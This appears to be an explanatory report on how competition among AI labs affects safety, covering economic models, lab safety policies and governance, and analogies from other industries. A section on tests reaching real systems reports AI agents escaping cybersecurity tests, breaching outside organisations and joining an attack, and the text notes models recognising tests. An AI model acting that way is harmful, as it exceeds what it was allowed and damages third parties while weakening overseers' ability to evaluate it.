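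Competition should push companies to fix the failure in the top row, but it gives them less reason to fix the others the more the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues compare this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Drivers therefore have their own reason to want working brakes, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday gains almost nothing from the filter that stops another user from making a weapon, and gets slower answers or higher prices because of it.

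AI customers, like airline passengers, can't judge the technology for themselves. Passengers can rely on regulators and a long record of safe flights, but a new AI model has no such record. Anthropic concedes in its draft prospectus that models can recognise tests, which limits what even their developer can know about them.

Amodei's claim that safety sells is probably right about control and reliability in everyday work. It is much less reassuring about catastrophes, which have to be prevented before customers have seen any harm.

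### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model the safety tax in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning the race, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts every developer. They use the model to study what happens when the price of computing power changes.

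If a developer spends an amount *X*<sub>p</sub> of computing power on performance and *X*<sub>s</sub> on safety, it gets

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × *p*<sup>−θ</sup>.

Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer's research is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The parameter θ represents the safety tax. If θ is high, each improvement in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. If it is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

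For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power increases the risk if θ is greater than α/β and reduces it if θ is less than α/β. The table shows why, using the example of a developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety. In this example, α and β are both one half, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

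| θ | Chance of avoiding disaster after doubling both | Increase in safety spending needed to stay at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 90% | 2 times |
| 2 | 86% | 4 times |

In the bottom row, a developer that doubles its spending on performance has to quadruple its spending on safety to stay equally safe. Racing developers won't do that, so cheap chips make them more dangerous and a tax on chips would make them safer. In the top row, safety improves faster than performance undermines it, so a tax on chips would make everyone less safe.

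Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness benefited similarly from larger models, which is mildly encouraging. The fall in the cost of Anthropic's filters is also encouraging, but in this model it may only mean that *A* rose. We can't infer much from either result about the cost of controlling systems far more capable than today's.

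In the model, helping a careful company pull ahead can also increase the risk of disaster if the help is too small. A small discount on computing power for one developer can do this because it intensifies the race without ending it. If the discount is large enough, the risk falls towards zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can afford to spend heavily on safety.

Which developer to subsidise also depends on what "careful" means. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster. If one developer thinks safety is difficult and the other thinks it is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks it is difficult. If their opinions are closer together, that subsidy can increase the risk. If the careful developer is instead the one that expects to lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its reckless rival. The reckless developer would cut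 corners to catch up, but has less reason to do so once it is ahead, and the careful one cuts fewer corners when it is behind.

These results are weak support for funding reckless companies. Jensen and colleagues found the patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove that they always hold. The examples have only two developers, and neither can leave the race. The guarantee that a large enough subsidy works also fails if developers want better performance for its own sake, as real ones surely do.

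### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A lab that wants to devote more computing power to safety has to take it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The paper uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, with its 75% risk of catastrophe, but here a regulator divides up one lab's computing power. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the period.

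| How the lab pays for extra safety work | Research | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| Customers give up more at first, then nothing | 50% | 26%, then 5% | 24%, then 45% | 52% |
| Research gives up a constant share | 41% | 14% | 45% | 55% |

In the second row, customers lose over a fifth of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value, because Gan assumes they drop their least valuable uses first. In the bottom row, they keep their share of computing power but lose the same amount of value because better models reach them about a month late.

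Spending on safety early works best because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes afterwards. Customers also lose less, since the early models are weaker and the lab has fewer computers to share out.

Whether to take computing power only from customers or also from research depends on whether all the research computers can start serving customers as soon as the research ends. If they can, finishing late is expensive, and it is better to take the computing power from customers now. If they can't, a delay costs little, and some of the computing power should come from research too. The bottom row of the table applies only to this second case.

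The answer also changes if research already has a very large share of the total. Taking one more percentage point from research then delays progress by less, and above a share of about 64%, taking computing power from research does less harm than taking it from customers in either case. Gan reads the prospectus as showing that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. He concludes from these figures that Anthropic should take computing power for safety from capability research rather than from customers, whose use it already has to ration. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

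The risk figures are illustrative, as in Gan's other model. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan that takes computing power only from customers cuts it to about 14%, and Gan's answer about whose computing power to take stays the same. That answer depends much more on how quickly customers run out of valuable uses for computing power. If extra computing power soon becomes almost worthless to them, it makes sense for them to keep what they have, because the lab would be taking the part they value most.

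In Gan's model, a regulator makes the choice and customers can't leave. A real lab that gave its customers a fifth less computing power would have to charge more or make them wait, and some would move to a rival. If the lab took the computing power from research instead, the loss wouldn't show until its next model turned out worse than it could have been.

### How much quality a monopolist would supply

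A single developer might not make its products as safe as they should be, even with no rival to take its customers. Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) and Eytan Sheshinski's *Price, Quality and Quantity Regulation in Monopoly Situations* (1976) show why a profit-seeking monopolist may supply either too little quality or too much.

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can raise it only until its least enthusiastic customers stop buying. It therefore judges an improvement by what those customers would pay for it, whereas society should consider the improvement's total value to all customers. Suppose a company has 100 customers and a safety improvement would cost it $400.

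| | Hesitant customers value it less | Hesitant customers value it more |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the most hesitant customer | $3 | $5 |
| Average value to all customers | $5 | $3 |
| Extra revenue for the monopolist | $300 | $500 |
| Total benefit to customers | $500 | $300 |
| What the monopolist does | Rejects a worthwhile improvement | Makes an improvement that isn't worth its cost |

Either case could apply to AI. If the most hesitant customers are casual users who find refusals annoying, a monopolist would provide less caution than hospitals and banks would like. If the most hesitant customers are businesses that haven't yet dared to use AI agents, it might provide more caution than its existing customers think worthwhile. Selling different versions to different groups, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, can reduce the mismatch.

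The example leaves out everyone who isn't a customer. If the improvement also prevented $1,000 of harm to outsiders, it would be worth making in both columns, but the monopolist's revenue wouldn't change. The monopolist would still reject the improvement in the first column unless its owners cared about outsiders or the law made it pay for the harm.

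## Whether a careful lab stays careful

A profit-seeking monopolist would skip a safety measure that protected only outsiders, unless its owners cared about them. Supporters of one careful leader are counting on its owners to care, and to keep caring when it becomes expensive. No AI lab has been a monopolist yet, but the leading labs have faced growing competitive pressure for several years, and anyone can compare their original promises with their current ones.

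### How rivals enter the written promises

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. All three now also address the possibility that other developers will be less careful.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. If another company releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the other company has done, and then meet three conditions:

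- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other company and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that another company's careless release limits what its own safeguards can achieve, since criminals can use the other model. But the first condition, that relaxing adds little risk, becomes easier to meet as more companies relax. After one dangerous release, a second adds less risk and a third less still, so each company could honestly conclude that its own relaxation hardly matters. The third condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the careless company, is also easy to meet. If that company blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 30% and still meet it.

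Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor it considers is the risk already coming from other companies' models. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to that judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected to a different change, which ended the requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further). OpenAI had left this change out of its list of revisions, and Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr.

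Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." The company had already called the security of AI models a collective-action problem in February 2025, because one developer's precautions are much less effective if the others don't match them. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it would also suit a company that preferred not to go first. The passage doesn't commit Google DeepMind to any minimum level of protection.

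### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, went further than either of these. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. An appendix sets out when it will delay.

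| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level can make such an argument | At least match their safety, delaying if necessary |
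| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means able to fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The present situation is close to one in which several labs are a few months apart and some have weak safeguards. None of the three rows covers that case, and the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop in it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others would pose the risk anyway, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body described below).

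Anthropic's stated reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab that almost stops still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. For Anthropic to be right, the research and influence it would lose by pausing would have to lower the risk by more than that, which they might, since Gan's slow lab does no extra safety work. Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that policy had shifted "toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

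People who follow Anthropic closely disagreed about the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter replied that the old text stated an unconditional commitment, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one if it had meant that.

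Both can be right about the text. In practice, Anthropic can now continue without adequate safeguards under the policy as written. Previously, it had to rewrite the policy in public first, which gave critics and employees a chance to object.

Anthropic also loosened the pledge at about the time when it might have started to constrain the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

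Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

### When the thresholds arrived

A written promise is only partial evidence of what a company will do. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 the company said that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI kept many Astra-related projects on hold until they met a tougher security standard, and that it began rewriting the framework.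 Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying staff couldn't proceed for "as long as it takes to get there".

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most dangerous abilities restricted. The company may have stopped, built what it needed and resumed, which is how the framework should work. But outsiders would need a lot of trust in a company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to restrict it.

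Anthropic has sometimes been more careful than its written policy requires. It delayed training in November, when it had no clear lead, so the policy's appendix on competitors probably didn't require the delay. Since April the policy has also stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic has also accepted a serious loss to keep a different kind of limit. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) recounts that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and that the US government designated it a supply-chain risk after talks broke down in February. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge that same month. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts that the company's record on military work is so clean, because its models had reached defence and intelligence agencies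 through the contractor Palantir since 2024.

Leaders at both companies have since promised more than their policies require, without saying who would enforce those promises. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI says it would rather forgo superintelligent AI than risk humanity losing control of its future. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary and "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

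### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to keep the company careful by putting a nonprofit board in charge. The board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, and investors had no vote on who ran the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Their revolt brought Altman back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

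OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed, but it lacked the support of the staff who would have to carry on the work. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The dispute shows that a board can't easily discipline a popular chief executive when a rival is ready to hire the whole company. Because the dispute was not clearly about safety, it doesn't show that the staff preferred money to caution.

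OpenAI then planned to restructure. In April 2025, twelve former employees told the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the change would encourage it to cut more corners on safety, Liberal.gr reports. OpenAI later abandoned the version of the plan in which the nonprofit would have given up control.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and their returns are no longer capped. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits in decisions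 about safety and security.

This is a fairly strong safeguard on paper, and a state official can now enforce part of it. But the two boards began with nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. If they tried to remove a chief executive again, they would also face many more shareholders with much more to lose.

### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

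Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who bought shares in November 2026 therefore can't outvote either group, so a hostile shareholder couldn't simply replace the directors with less careful ones.

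The safeguard is weaker if the founders and the Trust disagree. NPR reports that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders together can dissolve the Trust. Each founder therefore has a veto, which protects the Trust if at least one of them would side with the trustees. But if the founders' own 50.1% counts towards the shareholder majority, the seven could dissolve the Trust without anyone else's support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests. He thinks founders and employees could ally against the Trust and neutralise its power.

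The Trust's day-to-day powers are narrower than its power over the board. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) notes that the Trust won't run the company's operations. Since April, it has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. But the board must only consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy and doesn't need its approval. Trustees who objected could replace directors afterwards, but a disputed model might already be on sale by then.

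Shareholders can also press a company without voting. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's shares, or about $44 million each on average (under $18 million if the total includes the founders' stakes). Tallarita expects the share price to fall when the company makes costly decisions for safety's sake, so that everyone who works there loses money. The shares rose on the day Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, but a delay that short is a weak test of this prediction.

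Amodei argues that the listing makes caution easier by giving Anthropic more money, and in the short run he is probably right. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November. It owes $69.8 billion within a year for computing power and other commitments, so it could afford to stop for several months. But its commitments total $895.4 billion, and at the third quarter's rate it takes in about $68 billion a year. Its computing commitments make sense only if its revenue grows a great deal, so a pause of a year or two would be much harder to survive.

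Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley's law school said that the Trust and the founders had agreed to hold back Mythos "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." The arrangement has not yet been seriously tested by a disagreement between the two sides while a rival is ahead.

### A careful company without rivals

If labs loosen their promises because of competition, a lab without competitors might keep them. The policies partly support this. OpenAI could never use its clause about careless rivals. Anthropic would always be in the first row of its table, which requires it to delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. On paper, that is a stricter standard than it faces today.

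Anthropic would, however, decide whether its own argument was strong enough. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report, unless it depends on comparisons with competitors, in which case the board and the Trust must approve. Without competitors, that requirement would never apply. The table's third row relies on a rival embarrassing the company by introducing a better safeguard, and that could not happen either.

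With only one developer, a threat by employees to resign, like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI, would also be weaker, because they could not do the same work elsewhere. That would make it easier for a board to dismiss a reckless chief executive, but harder for staff to restrain one. Customers couldn't switch to a competitor either, and the threat of lawsuits would do little to prevent a global catastrophe that no company could pay for.

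The government could still discipline a sole developer, and it has shown that it can act quickly. In June it barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos on national security grounds, then lifted the ban within three weeks, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. But in the Pentagon dispute, the government punished the company for keeping a limit. Government pressure could make a sole developer more careful, or it could make the developer drop restrictions that officials found inconvenient.

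### Tests that reached real systems

METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined the July attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems. In another incident at OpenAI, an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom.

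The lab with the best reputation for safety made much the same mistake as its main rival. At least one of Anthropic's breaches happened three months or more before the public heard about it. The similarity casts some doubt on the idea that a careful lab is much less likely to have an accident, although three breaches at one company and one large attack by another's agents are too few to compare the two companies' accident rates.

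Much of the arithmetic about the number of developers assumes that labs fail independently, and the incidents also provide evidence about that assumption. Suppose each of two labs has a 10% chance in any year that a model escapes a test and enters someone else's computers. If the causes are separate, both labs will fail this way in 1% of years. If the cause is always a fault at a contractor that supplies tests to both, they will both fail in 10% of years. Similar failures in the same year are therefore some evidence of a shared cause, such as a contractor, similar training methods or a common belief that a test environment is sealed when it isn't.

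The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. If such failures are now common at every lab, two in one year is no great coincidence. Anthropic also disclosed its failure after OpenAI did, so it may have looked harder once OpenAI had reported a problem. If so, that favours having several developers, because one company's accident led another to find its own.

Shared faults weaken the case for merging labs, because the merged lab would probably still have them. They also weaken the case for keeping labs separate so that they can check one another.

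### Rules that spread between companies

Evidence supports Amodei's claim that careful companies raise everyone's standards. Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published one a few months later. In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to do so, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR also listed the parts these policies share, which in March 2025 included conditions for halting a planned release.

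Imitation doesn't explain all of this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments got 16 companies to promise such policies, and some of those companies might not have written one otherwise. But the governments could make a specific request because Anthropic and OpenAI had already provided examples. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, so the practice has spread least where American companies and officials have the least influence.

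Looser terms can spread the same way. Google DeepMind described security as a collective-action problem in February 2025, OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals that April, and Anthropic made its pause depend on its lead ten months later. The companies may have reached the same idea separately, since they face the same pressure. Either way, Anthropic weakened what had been the strongest promise, bringing it closer to the other labs' terms, and those labs didn't strengthen theirs.

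Copied practices are more secure once they become law. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the influence of company policies like Anthropic's on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI now covers its legal duties separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework whenever its leaders agree to, but it can't release itself from its legal duties. Any lasting effect careful labs have had probably came through what legislators borrowed from them.

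The three leading labs may soon write standards together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, is among those who suspect that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could protect their own position.

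### Independent scores

The best-known outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears about twice a year. For the July edition, seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with an overall C+. The table shows the top four.

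| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The top three do best at sharing information. They publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, tests and risks that outsiders can compare across companies. Like the promise to admit evaluators, this practice barely slows training, so it is easy to copy. All nine companies do badly on existential safety, which concerns whether they could keep control of AI at least as capable as people. Anthropic leads on governance but ties with OpenAI and Google DeepMind on risk assessment.

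Meta shows some signs of catching up. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) placed Meta in a group well behind the top three companies. By July, Meta had risen two places to fourth. xAI fell three places over the same period, so competition doesn't lead every company to improve.

The grades have serious limits. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so some of their low marks may reflect missing answers as well as poor practice. Mistral, which came last, says the method doesn't suit developers of open models. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, which favours companies that write a lot about safety. The institute also has strong views. Its president, Max Tegmark, said AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" when he announced the results.

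The reviewers can also grade only what they know about. When they gave Anthropic the best marks in early July, at least one of its models had already broken into a real organisation's systems, and the company disclosed the break-in about three weeks later.

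## Competition and safety in other industries

A drug company can earn a great deal by getting a new medicine to market a year before its rivals, yet drug companies don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and lost customers make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. If that is right, the effect of competition on safety depends heavily on the incentives companies face.

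Evidence from car inspection, nuclear power, banking and aviation mostly fits this view. It suggests that four conditions help determine whether competition makes companies more or less careful: whether customers can see, and care about, how safe a product is, whether the company pays for its accidents, whether it has future profits to lose, and whether a regulator enforces a minimum safety standard.

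### Customers who prefer a lenient inspector

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

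*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's age, mileage and model. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, enough to pass about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

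| Cars or stations | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 points |
| Cars built from 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier to cheat | +0.25 |
| Cars built since 2001 | about 0 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less | about 0 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

Some stations test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a telephone company's vans, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby. This makes it less likely that garages in busy areas were simply learning tricks from their neighbours.

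Bennett and colleagues say that new stations lead the "race to the bottom", but their figures support this only in crowded areas. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. They estimate that new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had about five rivals, and the average station had 1.6. They also warn that the results can't prove cause and effect.

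Customers in this market can see what they are buying, and what they want is bad for everyone else. AI companies face similar demand from users who want fewer refusals, and a company that wants to keep those users has a reason to relax its filters. Business customers who want an agent that obeys instructions create pressure in the opposite direction.

The comparison is even closer for companies that audit AI labs. The White House Accord calls for an external auditor. If each lab can choose and pay its own, auditors will compete for labs much as garages compete for drivers, and a lab that dislikes one auditor's findings could hire another. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors, who would then be more like the fleet stations with no customers to lose.

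Competition doesn't always have this effect, even in theory. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small companies can resist misconduct if companies respond to a new rival by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people asked to take part in it. An engineer asked to remove a safeguard against biological weapons might react more strongly than a garage owner passing one dirty car, who probably feels little.

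### Who pays for an accident

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with price-regulated utilities.

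Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman cautions that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. She argues that safety improved because an independent plant earns nothing while it is shut. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that makes $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs would lose about $720,000 for each day it was shut. Regulated utilities could recover their costs through the prices they charged, so a shutdown may have hurt them less.

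The improvement may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) examined emergency shutdowns, corrected several problems with the data and methods of earlier research, and found much smaller effects. The effect was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that competition did no measurable harm than the claim that it made reactors safer.

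Ownership also became more concentrated in the same period. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) reports that three companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. It associates deregulation and consolidation together with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly from shorter shutdowns. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the others, which might make all of them safer. But the 10% figure measures output, so it is weak evidence about whether consolidation improved safety.

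Even if independent owners did take better care of their reactors, they had less reason to protect the public once an accident had begun. The author Kenneth Bergeron, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, says owners paid for costly measures to prevent the core from melting because a meltdown would destroy the plant and its income. They were more reluctant to strengthen the containment building, which would protect the neighbours but wouldn't bring back the lost income. US law also limits what owners have to pay after a nuclear accident.

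AI companies may make the same distinction. OpenAI lost some research time because of the Hugging Face attack, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent escapes, although at present they largely decide how long to pause research after one. They have less reason to pay for measures that would limit the harm an escape does to others.

Protecting customers from losses can lead companies to take more risk. The Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits* examines early American state laws that insured bank deposits. The laws took effect at different times, which helped separate their effect from that of regional economic troubles. Banks took more risk under these laws because insured depositors no longer had a reason to avoid risky banks. If a government promised to cover businesses' losses from AI failures, those businesses would have less reason to choose a careful developer.

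### Having something to lose

Deposit insurance had existed across the United States for decades before it caused major problems in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that banks had been careful until then because limits on competition made their charters, or licences to operate, valuable. As competition increased, charters lost value and banks had less to lose by failing.

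Suppose a loan has a 50% chance of earning a bank $20 million and a 50% chance of bankrupting it, in which case the insurer repays the depositors. If the bank's charter is worth $50 million in future profits, the loan has an expected gain of $10 million and an expected loss of $25 million, so the bank doesn't make the loan. If competition reduces the charter's value to $10 million, the expected loss falls to $5 million and the bank makes it.

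Keeley tested this idea on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors considered them safer.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They described the existing evidence as "mixed" and pointed out that concentration can also make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest on loans, and borrowers may then take greater risks to repay them.

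For example, a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $112, or a risky one that returns $118 half the time and nothing otherwise. It repays nothing if the risky project fails.

| Interest rate | Profit from the safe project | Expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $8 | $7 |
| 8% | $4 | $5 |

At the higher rate, the business chooses the risky project, so the bank is more likely to lose its money even though it has not become less careful.

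Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, found that banks in more competitive markets were less likely to fail, both among about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and among about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. This contradicts Keeley's result, but the two studies cover very different banks and periods. Keeley followed large banks while their markets were opening up, whereas the US sample in the later study covers a single year. Economists still disagree about which effect is usually stronger.

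Both mechanisms could operate in AI. Leading labs have valuable businesses to protect, and new competitors would reduce that value, as in Keeley's account. But if one dominant lab charged high prices for a well-protected model, some customers would use cheaper open-weight models with weaker safeguards. The public could then become less safe even if the lab itself was very careful.

A high valuation also doesn't reliably indicate that an AI company will be cautious. Anthropic's shares were recently worth around 30 times its annual revenue, so most of that value depends on future growth. Shareholders in a bank with a valuable charter want it to avoid risks that could end its business, but shareholders who paid for rapid growth may want the company to take more risks, especially if it looks likely to fall behind. Anthropic's large computing commitments add to this pressure.

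Airlines provide further evidence that financial pressure can affect safety. A 1990 study by the economist Nancy Rose of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially among smaller airlines. An airline short of money can postpone maintenance or hire less experienced pilots, and passengers won't notice for a long time. But poor management might cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that low profits make an airline less safe.

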